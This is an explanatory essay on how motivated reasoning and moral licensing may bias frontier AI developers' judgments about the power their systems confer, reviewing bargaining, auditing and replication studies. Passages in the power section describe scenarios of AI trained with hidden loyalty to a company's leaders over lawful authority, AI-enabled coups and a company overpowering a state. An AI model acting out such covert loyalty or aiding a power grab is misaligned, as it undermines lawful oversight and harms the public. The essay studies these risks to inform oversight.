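# Motivated reasoning among AI developers about the power their systems confer

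## What motivated reasoning is, and what power AI developers hold

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a wish for a certain conclusion affects how someone seeks, weighs or remembers evidence, usually without that person noticing. Psychologists use the idea to explain ordinary cases, such as students who expect to do well because they remember their good marks better than their bad ones. It may also affect the people who build advanced AI. Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, employ many of the people who understand those models best, and governments and the public depend on them to learn what the models can do. Those people also own shares and hold jobs whose value depends on the models' success. So the people who know the most about a powerful system often gain the most from a view of who should control it that favors them.

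That does not make the favorable view wrong. A surgeon earns a fee for performing an operation they recommend, but the patient may still need it. The fee is a reason to get a second opinion. Critics of the AI companies have books to sell, donors to satisfy and reputations to protect, so the same caution applies to their conclusions.

Several AI companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary by company. Some expect to go on to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. The effects of acting on a mistaken belief about who should run a superintelligence could be very hard to undo, whereas the same mistake about a search engine does limited damage.

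### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Much later research starts from a distinction that the psychologist Kunda drew in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Kunda's claim is that both goals act on the same thing, namely which beliefs a person calls to mind and which rules of inference the person applies to them. An accuracy goal favors the beliefs and rules that seem most appropriate to the problem, and a directional goal favors those that seem most likely to deliver the wanted answer. (Kunda files both under "motivated reasoning"; the definition above covers only the directional kind.)

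Roughly, a person who wants to reach a conclusion first searches memory for facts and principles that would support it. If those are not enough, the person combines them to form new beliefs that do. For example, a student who wants to believe in their future academic success recalls past successes, then works out a theory of why their personality suits academic life. If the case looks good enough to persuade a neutral observer, the person accepts the conclusion and feels entitled to it. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this state. The person has reasoned properly from the facts that came to mind, but has not noticed that a different wish would have brought other facts to mind, perhaps enough to justify the opposite conclusion.

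The need to justify a belief also limits motivated reasoning. Kunda writes that a wish can shape a belief "only to the extent that reason permits", so people often have to accept conclusions they dislike.

That limit is tighter for some questions than for others. An engineer who hopes that a new model can write working software can quickly find out by running the software. Nobody can test whether a company would use a superintelligence well, and an intelligent person can make a respectable case for either answer. A commenter on the forum post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* made a similar point about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. The commenter argued that facts rarely refute beliefs about how hard alignment will be, so beliefs that merely feel good can persist.

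AI developers also have ready-made arguments for seeking power. Any company with a rival can use the replacement argument, the claim that abstaining is pointless or harmful because someone else, perhaps worse, would do the same thing. Developers may also be influenced by moral licensing, a proposed effect in which a past good deed makes a later questionable one feel or look more acceptable. For example, a founder who has funded years of safety research might judge the company's next bid for influence more kindly because of it.

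Kunda's evidence on accuracy goals came mostly from experiments in which researchers gave people more reason to avoid a wrong answer without making any one answer more attractive. In a simulated murder trial, the psychologist Philip Tetlock told some participants that they would have to justify their views to others, and those participants gave less undue weight to whatever evidence came first. The warning worked only if they received it before they saw the evidence. If that carries over to companies, a board that wants this benefit would have to tell a team that it must justify its conclusions before the team reads the test results. In several studies, incentives or appeals to be accurate left a bias in place, and in one, irrelevant information weakened the predictions of people who expected to justify them more than it weakened other people's.

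The participants in these experiments had no reason to prefer one answer. An executive deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to be right but also strongly wants the answer to be yes. Experiments that give people a personal stake in the answer are more directly relevant to that situation.

In the 1970s, critics pointed out that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without any motive. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believed. Kunda answered by specifying the mental steps through which a wish could act, so that experimenters could test for them. But the ambiguity remains for any single AI executive. Someone who founded a company out of a conviction that careful people should lead the field will probably find evidence of the company's care persuasive, whether or not they own shares in it.

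### Lying, error, rationalization and selection

Several other things can produce a convenient belief or the appearance of one, and the simplest is lying. An executive who thinks a model is dangerous and tells a regulator that it is safe may have reasoned well and then misreported the conclusion, whereas a motivated reasoner believes what they say. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* disputes a common story that motivated reasoning evolved to help people negotiate with others, using examples in which there is nobody else to persuade, such as someone playing a computer game alone past bedtime who decides that another half hour won't hurt. Its own explanation, that a short-sighted part of the mind supplies excuses to a part that plans for the long term, is speculative, and several commenters preferred other mechanisms. The examples still show that people can deceive themselves without trying to deceive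 anyone else.

Motivated reasoning can be harder for outsiders to detect than lying. During discovery in a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant internal documents, which can expose a lie when private messages contradict public statements. But motivated reasoners will tend to write the same thing in private as in public.

Unlike motivated reasoning, honest error doesn't depend on wanting a particular conclusion. Suppose an outside tester with no stake in the result uses clumsy prompts, gets poor answers, and reports that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. The report happens to suit the developer, but the tester has made an ordinary mistake and would probably accept a better test readily.

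Rationalization is justifying a decision after making it, with reasons one sincerely believes. A company might sign a defense contract because it needs the money, and a month later its managers might believe they signed to keep military AI in responsible hands. In motivated reasoning, what people want can influence their judgment earlier, while they are still gathering evidence. The two reinforce each other, since people who sincerely believe their justification for one decision can use it to support the next.

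A selection effect is a pattern that comes from who joins or stays in a group, without anyone changing their mind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with their own ideas about how to develop AI, according to ABC News in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Such a departure can leave opinion more uniform at the old company, and the new one tends to attract people who agree with its founders. A survey of either workforce might then show near-unanimous trust in the employer, and every respondent might have held that view before joining.

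Two other tendencies can accompany any of this. Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge what benefits oneself as fair or true. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself, which gives both developers and their critics some reason to distrust their own sense of being fair.

### The kinds of power at issue

Writers on AI and power often sort power into broad types. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists political, economic, military, technological and epistemic power (control over facts and knowledge). A frontier developer's power is easier to see in more concrete terms.

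The most basic power is control of the models and the computing capacity that runs them. Whoever has both decides what a model may do, how many copies run at once, and who can use them. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI researcher Cotra described how this control could grow into power over a state. The top companies are now within a few months of each other. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in ability, until only the leading company's AI can defend anyone against that same AI. Police forces and armies would then depend on that company. If its staff had trained the AI to obey the chief executive instead of the lawful chain of command, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be in the hands of foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons.

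In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify closely related dangers: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, loyalties that outsiders would struggle to detect, and exclusive access to abilities that would help a few people seize power.

Cotra's scenario depends heavily on speed, because no decisive lead opens up if rivals keep pace. One commenter on the essay thought governments were more likely to take over the AI companies in whole or in part, which would transfer the power without dispersing it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He was speaking as a private citizen in an interview that Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026).

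AI developers can already influence their users. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, according to Adam Fry, who leads the company's consumer products (IT之家, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). When OpenAI changes how the model answers questions about a war, a vaccine or OpenAI itself, the change can reach a large part of that audience within days. It can have a political effect even if nobody at the company intends one.

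Economic weight is the power that comes closest to a personal motive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It went public in November 2026 and was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026) reports that employees' equity was worth over $270 billion at that day's closing price, and cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees, out of about 5,300, held more than $10 million each. A chart by the financier Steven Rattner, which Herbst discusses in *Fourteen to One* (2026), puts the co-founders' stakes at another $163 billion. Many of the researchers who judge whether Anthropic's models are safe therefore very probably hold equity in the company.

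Leverage over governments is harder to quantify. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that it recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, describes the relationship as a joint wager, which suggests that each side depends on the other: an administration that has staked its economic record on AI has less freedom to restrain the companies, and the companies have tied themselves to one president.

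Companies and their backers also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums), started in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from donors who included OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that the PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while committees that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. If political spending is a sign of bias, that applies to both sides.

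Finally, developers write the rules their models follow. Anthropic's rules for Claude are in a document it calls a constitution. The company once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise it, but the journalist Lovely objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that the companies alone decide whether and how to use such advice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that representative governments could have some input into the constitution, though not yet, because legislatures are slow. Amodei also says legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, but Lovely doubts that he would ever accept being fully subordinate to any government.

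This argument shows how little we can conclude from a motive. Legislatures are slow, and a company that waited for one might leave its model without sensible rules for years. But the argument also leaves Amodei's own company to write the rules. Someone with a directional goal would welcome this argument, and someone without one might well reach it too. Lovely, who quotes their own book in the essay, also has a reason to want the sharper reading.

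### Estimates of extreme concentration

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by nonplus, published by the research organization Forethought on November 26, 2026, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would get about 12%, plus whatever chance they give to the same outcome if either assumption fails.

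Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. The second route also involves company leaders, so the 8% understates their part in the 23%.

The company-only number is fairly low because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. In Cotra's scenario, those means no longer work because the police and the army already run on the company's AI. Much of the disagreement is about whether officials would notice and act before that point.

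nonplus is open about how soft the numbers are. The ranges are wide, and they mix gut estimates with a simple model that takes more detailed gut estimates as its inputs. No record of past cases exists to check them against, so Kunda's limit is as loose for forecasters as it is for executives, and an organization that studies power concentration has its own reasons to find the danger large. The ranking of the routes, with governments involved in most of the risk, probably deserves more weight than the percentages.

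## How a personal stake changes the reading of evidence

Researchers have found signs that wanting something to be true can bias people at each step of reasoning: how they search for evidence, how much proof they require, how they weigh findings and how they remember them. Most of the experiments used students and small sums of money.

### Choosing what to find out

People can avoid an unwelcome conclusion by not collecting the evidence for it. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested this by letting participants either take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When participants could see all the amounts, 74% chose the even split. In another version, they saw only their own $6 or $5. The stranger's amounts were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, the $6 option was better for both people. Participants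 could click to reveal the stranger's amounts for free, but about 44% never did. Among participants whose hidden amounts matched the first version, only 38% chose the even split.

Many of these people apparently cared less about being fair than about not knowingly being unfair. Only 32 people made the choice with hidden amounts, but *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled later experiments of this kind and also found that about 40% of participants avoided the information.

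Avoiding evidence becomes motivated reasoning when the person later treats the absence of bad news as a good sign. Avoidance alone does not qualify, because someone who declines to look may hold no false belief. An AI company that has never tested whether its chatbot manipulates users can truthfully report that it has found no evidence of manipulation, and its own staff may come to find that reassuring. But looking took only a click in the experiment, while a good study of manipulation might take a company months, so the lack of a study is weaker evidence of avoidance than a participant's failure to click.

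People also choose what to compare themselves with. When teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania negotiated over pay, they looked at what comparable districts paid. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a study of these negotiations in which each side tended to name comparison districts that supported its own position. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, notes that the study was not an experiment and that the negotiators may have named those districts as a bargaining tactic, without thinking the list was fair.

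### Deciding how much proof to ask for

People often check bad news more carefully than good news. In an experiment in *Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992), students dipped a paper strip in their own saliva to test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed color. The researchers had told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Students who got the bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

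Repeating a worrying test is sensible, but a team that never repeats the reassuring ones will miss errors that make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time, and a team accepts every pass, reruns every failure once, and goes by the second result. If errors on the two runs are independent, the team will pass the dangerous model 36% of the time (20% on the first run, plus 20% of the remaining 80%), even if it had a good reason for each rerun.

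A personal stake can also affect which standard of fairness people prefer. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, describe a study by Messick and Sentis in which people imagined that one worker had earned $25 for 7 hours, and set fair pay for another who had worked 10. People who imagined being the 10-hour worker asked for $35.24 on average, almost exactly the same hourly rate. When the 10-hour worker was someone else, the average was $30.29. Equal hourly pay and more equal total pay are both reasonable principles, and people leaned toward the one that favored them. Technical competence and an electoral mandate are also both reasonable grounds for deciding who should control powerful AI, and it would not be surprising if AI companies gave more weight to the first and governments to the second.

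### Weighing the same file from two sides

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on biased weighing of evidence. The researchers gave pairs of public policy and law students the same 27 pages of material from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a traffic accident. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both students knew they had the same material. A Texas judge had read the same file and set an award of $30,560, which the students learned only at the end.

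Before negotiating, each student wrote down what a fair settlement would be and guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, after which the judge's award applied. Each five-minute round of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, with $10,000 worth one real dollar. The students knew that the other side would not see their guesses. Landeo (2014) explains in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* that this removed any reason to inflate a guess as a bargaining move.

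The researchers varied when students learned their roles. In pairs who knew their roles from the start, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by $18,555 on average, and 72% of pairs settled. Other students learned their roles just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their guesses. In those pairs the average gap was $6,936, small enough to be due to chance, and 94% settled.

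In earlier versions of the experiment, pairs with more self-serving guesses settled less often, but some other trait, such as stubbornness, could have caused both. Varying the timing at random rules that out. It also suggests that most of the bias arises during the reading, because students in both groups had the same incentives once they sat down to bargain. The researchers had expected this because they thought people find it easier to slant information as they take it in than to shift a neutral estimate they have already made.

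The same team later got similar results from business students who knew their roles from the start (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff 1997, *Creating Convergence*). In the comparison group, the gap between the two sides' guesses was $21,783 and only 65% of pairs settled. A second group, whose members first listed the weaknesses in their own case, did much better on both measures. Across both groups, the guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not.

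Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, independently reran the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing the roles early again reduced settlements, but by substantially less. Their Bayesian replication analysis, which compares how well the new data fit an effect like the original one with how well they fit no effect, mostly favored no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful and think the tightly controlled laboratory explains the smaller effect. It is at least as plausible that the 1995 settlement rates exaggerate how much a stake disrupts bargaining.

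The replication did support the proposed mechanism. Participants who knew their roles early gave more weight to their own side's legal arguments, and in Hippel and Hoeppner's analysis this accounted for the whole effect on settlement. But the effect was small and uncertain, so this explanation is uncertain too.

For AI developers, the biased judgment matters more than the failure to settle, and other studies have found it too. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which participants with assigned roles gave their own verdicts on a case after hearing that the judge had already decided it. Their verdicts still leaned toward their assigned side, even though they could no longer affect the outcome. Spamann (2024) found the same bias in law students who had worked on a case for 40 minutes or less. More preparation may not help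 much, since students in a moot court competition that Spamann cites were still biased after spending a median of over 30 hours on their case.

### What people remember

Thompson and Loewenstein also ran two experiments on pay disputes. In the first, 42 business students negotiated in pairs, one for a union and one for the management of a small steel company. When asked what wage a neutral third party would think fair, the union side said $10.61 on average and the management side said $10.46. Under the game's rules, that 15-cent gap was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. The average strike lasted 7.4 days, and a seven-day strike cost the union $595,000 and management more than $1.4 million. Strikes tended to last longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair wage were further apart.

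In the second experiment, negotiators remembered more of the facts that favored their own position, and those with a stronger memory bias also had more self-serving ideas of what was fair. This doesn't establish that the memory bias caused the self-serving judgments. Negotiators rehearse their own arguments a lot, so they may remember those better simply because they have repeated them. Policy staff at an AI company get the same kind of practice by explaining to regulators every week why a model is safe, and so do campaigners who explain why it isn't.

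Background information about the dispute made the bias worse. Thompson and Loewenstein argue that biased reading, recall and weighting all require some complexity. If a dispute depends on one plain fact, there is little to select from, but a large body of evidence usually contains something to support each side. The evidence on whether an advanced AI model is safe can run to hundreds of test results of uneven quality, which leaves a lot of room for this kind of selection.

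### How small distortions add up

A simple calculation shows how far a modest bias can move a conclusion. Suppose an engineer starts out thinking that a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then four independent findings come in. Two are favorable, and each is three times as likely to turn up if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Statisticians call that a likelihood ratio of 3. The other two are unfavorable, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. To update, the engineer multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

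1 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1

The good and bad news cancel out, and the probability that the model is safe stays at 50%.

Now suppose the engineer gives the bad news half weight. Multiplying ratios adds their logarithms, so half weight means halving each logarithm, which turns 1/3 into its square root, about 0.58. Together the two bad findings multiply the odds by 1/3 instead of 1/9, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the engineer is 75% confident that the model is safe.

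| What the person does with the four findings | Final odds that the model is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs all four fairly | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Gives the bad news half weight | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Never looks for, or forgets, one piece of bad news | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Gives the good news half weight | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Missing one of the two bad findings has the same effect as giving both half weight. So an outsider who hears only that the engineer is 75% confident can't tell whether the engineer looked for evidence selectively, weighed it selectively or forgot some of it. The last row could describe a critic of the company, who has the same four findings as the engineer and the same habit of discounting unwelcome ones, but ends up 25% confident.

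The error grows with more evidence. Given ten favorable and ten unfavorable findings of the same strength, a person who weighs them fairly still arrives at 50%, while someone who gives the unfavorable ones half weight arrives at odds of 243 to 1, or more than 99%. The half weight is only an illustration, since none of these experiments measured such a figure for AI developers. Giving a finding less weight can be correct, for example when the test was badly designed, as long as the person would also discount an equally bad test that gave good news.

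### Professionals with a client to please

Results from students who play a role for an hour may not apply to professionals, who have training and a reputation to protect. Auditors are a useful comparison for AI developers because the company whose accounts they judge usually pays them. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe a study that gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company that had prepared the accounts had hired them, and half imagined working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules.

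Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman then asked whether people in this position believe their own slanted judgments. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), they compared what participants said publicly on behalf of an interested party with what they judged privately, when they had a clear incentive to be objective. The private judgments were slanted in the same direction as the public ones. Someone lying for a client would have dropped the slant in private, so the participants probably believed what they had said.

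The 139 auditors had only an imaginary client. Fees from a real client could strengthen the bias, but the risk of lawsuits and inspections in a real audit could weaken it. A later field trial in India examined the effect of real payment by changing how auditors were paid.

Practising lawyers' predictions in their own cases lean toward their own side, but as Spamann notes, lawyers also choose which side to work for, so their stake in the case may not be the cause. A lawyer who represents injured motorcyclists may have chosen that work out of a belief that such clients usually deserve to win. The same selection effect complicates surveys of AI company staff.

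### How builders of AI agents rank risks

In *The Perils of Agency* (June 2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks with some independence. The developers came from different product teams, and each interview lasted about an hour. The developers first filled in a questionnaire about which risks were relevant to their product. In the interview, they ranked five of those risks, picked at random by the researchers, and explained the order. They also mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce.

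The developers mostly prioritized risks that threatened the product. Fourteen talked about the quality of the agent's work, 13 about whether users would adopt it, 12 about failures once it was in use, and 11 about breaking regulations. They were less keen on safeguards that interfered with other goals. Twenty-two said that safeguards added engineering costs, 12 that they made the agent less useful, and 10 that they competed with business priorities. One developer put off addressing the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

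The developers paid less attention to harms to people outside the product team's view. In a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, job losses and privacy were among the public's main worries about AI, but neither was a central concern for these developers. Fourteen of them did worry about privacy where it affected the product, since agents might leak company secrets or personal data. Lee and colleagues think the companies' procedures for spotting risks left few ways for the wider harms to come up. They do not conclude that the developers were unaware of those harms.

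All this fits motivated reasoning, but ordinary incentives would produce the same ranking. A developer who wants to ship an agent has a reason to see the risks that would delay it as remote or as someone else's job, and 15 of the 35 described having limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built or that fell outside their role. But a developer could also understand every risk perfectly and still rank them in this order because the employer rewards working products. The ranking shows where developers put their effort, which need not depend on misjudging how likely or serious a harm is. Regulation, for instance, can move a risk up the list by making it expensive, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger.

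Some of the findings are also hard to explain by motivated reasoning. Several developers gave a risk higher priority because they did not yet know how to reduce it, whereas wishful thinkers would be more inclined to downplay it. Seventeen worried that their safeguards worked inconsistently, and one called a disclaimer on the team's own product "a crappy solution". But 14 said they worried less about a risk when they trusted the system, including one who said the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore". That confidence may have been justified. The study relied on developers' own reports and did not compare their confidence with how often their agents failed.

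The sample is also limited, because all 35 interviewees worked for one company and the researchers recruited only developers who had already worked on reducing risks. These developers were probably more alert to risk than most. The interviewer worked at IBM Research, which may have made some interviewees more guarded. The interviewees were building products for uses such as customer support, and the interviews did not cover whether their employer should have power over markets or governments.

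A test of motivated reasoning in AI developers would have to be more like the motorcycle case. Researchers could give developers the same test records for an agent, randomly choose which developers would ship it, and pay everyone for accurate private predictions of how often it would fail. If the developers who were going to ship it predicted fewer failures, the ordinary incentive to release a product could not easily explain the difference.

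## Whether past good deeds excuse later claims to power

AI developers often have good deeds to point to, such as safety research or large gifts to charity. If such deeds make a later questionable act easier to accept, an effect called moral licensing, these developers might be quicker than others to approve an arrangement that gives their company more power, even if they would earn nothing from it. Psychologists have published hundreds of papers on licensing and related effects, but many of the findings have not held up when other researchers repeated the experiments.

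### Credits and credentials

In the first proposed route, moral credits, good deeds add to a balance that bad deeds draw down. Someone who volunteers all day can then do something selfish and still feel like a decent person overall. In the second route, moral credentials, good deeds change how the later act is interpreted. A manager who has hired many women may turn one down and feel sure that sexism had nothing to do with it. A person using credits can know that the later act is wrong, whereas a person with credentials no longer sees it as wrong, or expects that others won't.

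*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) sets out different predictions for the two routes. Credentials should work only if the two acts are of the same kind and the second is ambiguous, because a record of fair hiring doesn't make theft look innocent. Credits can carry over from one kind of act to another, such as from recycling to cheating, but should fail when the second act would make the person a blatant hypocrite.

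Credentials fit AI developers better. A company that keeps its best model to itself may be acting out of caution or grabbing power, and its record can influence which interpretation seems right. Credentials are also closer to motivated reasoning, because they can change what a person believes about the act.

### The hiring experiments

This research grew quickly after *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reported three experiments on Princeton students. In the first, students judged whether five sexist statements were right or wrong. One group read claims about "most" women, such as that most women are not really smart, and another read the same claims about "some" women. The "most" versions were easier to reject, so that group had more chances to show that they were not sexist. Everyone then imagined hiring a sales representative for a cement company,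 in a trade that sounded rough and male, and said whether the job suited one sex better. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, men who had judged the "most" statements averaged 5.1 in favor of a man, against 4.4 for men who had judged the "some" statements. Women's answers hardly differed between the two groups.

Researchers have copied the second experiment, with 132 students, most closely. Students first chose among five applicants for a consulting job. The clearly best applicant's photograph showed a white man, a white woman or a Black man, depending on the group. The students then made a second decision, about either the cement job or a post in a police force with a racist culture. Those whose best applicant had been a woman or a Black man leaned further toward a man or a white person the second time, averaging 4.8 against 4.4 for the other students.

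The students earned this credential very easily, just by picking the best-qualified person, which is little evidence of how they would treat anyone else. Monin and Miller also thought that the credential freed people to voice an opinion they already held. If so, licensing changes what people are willing to say but not what they believe. A founder with a strong safety record might likewise admit to a wish for control that they had all along.

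The third experiment tested whether the credential had to be visible to others. Some students made the second choice for a new experimenter who did not know about their first choice. They favored a white officer about as much as students who had the same experimenter throughout (4.8 and 4.9, against 4.2 for students with no credential). Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work partly by reassuring people about themselves, but the experiment had only 30 students, split among three groups.

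### How the evidence weakened

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of d = 0.31, meaning that people who had done a good deed behaved worse on average than people who hadn't, by 0.31 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow similar bell curves and we pair people at random, one from each group, the person who did the good deed would behave worse in about 59 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

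A simple two-group experiment needs about 330 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, but the 91 studies averaged 81 people. Small studies mostly reach statistical significance when chance has exaggerated the effect, so if journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high. Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

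*Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) reanalyzed the data from earlier meta-analyses with two statistical corrections. One reduced the estimated effect to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the other reduced it to 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspected the first was too low and the second too high, so the true effect probably lies between them.

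*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken and colleagues, 2014) had already reported three failed direct replications of a well-known result in which people who wrote about their own good traits gave less to charity. The largest attempt had 940 participants. Many Labs, a project that repeats experiments at many sites, did reproduce Monin and Miller's finding, but Ferguson and colleagues report that the effect shrank from 0.87 to 0.15.

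*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment online with 932 Americans. It was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data. The effect of credentials was between 0.02 and 0.08 when the second decision concerned ethnicity. When it concerned gender, the effect was between −0.50 and −0.38, meaning credentials were associated with less favoritism toward men. The editor's assessment, *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (Chambers, 2024), called the result a "resounding non-replication".

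The reviewer Štěpán Bahník suggested that people may understand the first hiring task differently than they did twenty years ago. Students in 2001 perhaps felt they were choosing the Black applicant despite his race, while people today may feel they are choosing him because of it. That could explain why this version failed, but it doesn't support the effect in general.

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from the literature because a failed replication of one famous study might be bad luck. Doctoral students each repeated one study with 2.5 times the original number of participants. Of the 25 findings they tested, 8% (two findings, one only marginally significant) showed licensing, 20% showed the opposite and 72% showed no clear effect. In the original studies, 73% had shown licensing.

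### Whether licensing needs an audience

Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online, where participants sit alone at a screen. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* that this is why so many recent replication attempts have failed. They pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted them by whether anyone could see what the participants did. The licensing effect was g = 0.65 when someone was watching and 0.13 when nobody was (g is d with a small correction for sample size). After correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and −0.01.

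| Estimate | Effect size | Pairs in which the person with the good deed behaves worse |
|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.31 | 59 in 100 |
| Kuper and Bott, two corrections | −0.05 and 0.18 | 49 and 55 in 100 |
| Xiao and colleagues, ethnicity | 0.02 to 0.08 | 51 to 52 in 100 |
| Xiao and colleagues, gender | −0.50 to −0.38 | 36 to 39 in 100 |
| Rotella and colleagues, observed | 0.65, corrected 0.51 | 68, corrected 64 in 100 |
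| Rotella and colleagues, unobserved | 0.13, corrected −0.01 | 54, corrected 50 in 100 |

Rotella and colleagues' explanation is that a good reputation takes more effort to earn than to keep. Once other people think well of someone, that person can behave slightly worse in front of them without losing their good opinion. Someone who is alone has no such opinion to rely on. Being watched could trigger the change in behavior without any conscious thought about reputation.

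The estimate for observed behavior depends on only 11 results from 546 people, and the corrected figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 0.79. The observed and unobserved results also come from different studies, which differed in more than whether someone was watching. Monin and Miller's third experiment points the other way, but with only 30 students it is weak evidence. Ferguson and colleagues found no significant difference between studies with one audience and studies that appeared to have two, though this is a slightly different test because a participant with two audiences may still be observed both times. On balance, licensing in private is probably very weak or absent, and licensing in front of others is plausible but needs a large experiment designed to test it.

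If that is right, licensing has more to do with reputation than with private conscience. It would then be better at explaining what executives feel able to ask of a board or minister who already admires the company than why an executive reading test results alone sincerely believes the company can be trusted with more power. Executives of frontier developers spend much of their working lives in front of such people, so the experiments in which participants were observed may be more relevant.

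Past good deeds can also influence how outsiders judge a company. Rotella and colleagues cite research in which observers judged people with an established good reputation less harshly. A regulator who would object to a secretive company keeping its best model to itself might accept this from a company known for caution. Checking the executives' thinking would not reveal the problem, because the regulator is the one making the allowance.

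### When the employer does the good deed

Most employees of an AI company did not write its mission or pay for its charity. But some psychologists think people can borrow moral credentials from a group they belong to, and a few studies have looked for this at work.

For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and told some of them about the firm's good works. In that group, 24% more workers shirked their main duties. List and Momeni tracked the cheating on MTurk, an online marketplace for temporary work, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The reputation account predicts little licensing in online work, so the result counts against that account. But the workers may have decided that a generous employer would be less bothered by shirking.

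Staff who believe in their work may respond differently. *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?* reports two field studies and an experiment in which people who found their jobs meaningful helped others more if their employer was socially responsible, while people who did not find their jobs meaningful helped less. Many AI researchers say they took their jobs because the work matters, so they might be expected to follow the first pattern. But the studies looked at helping and volunteering, which are very different from deciding who should control a superintelligence.

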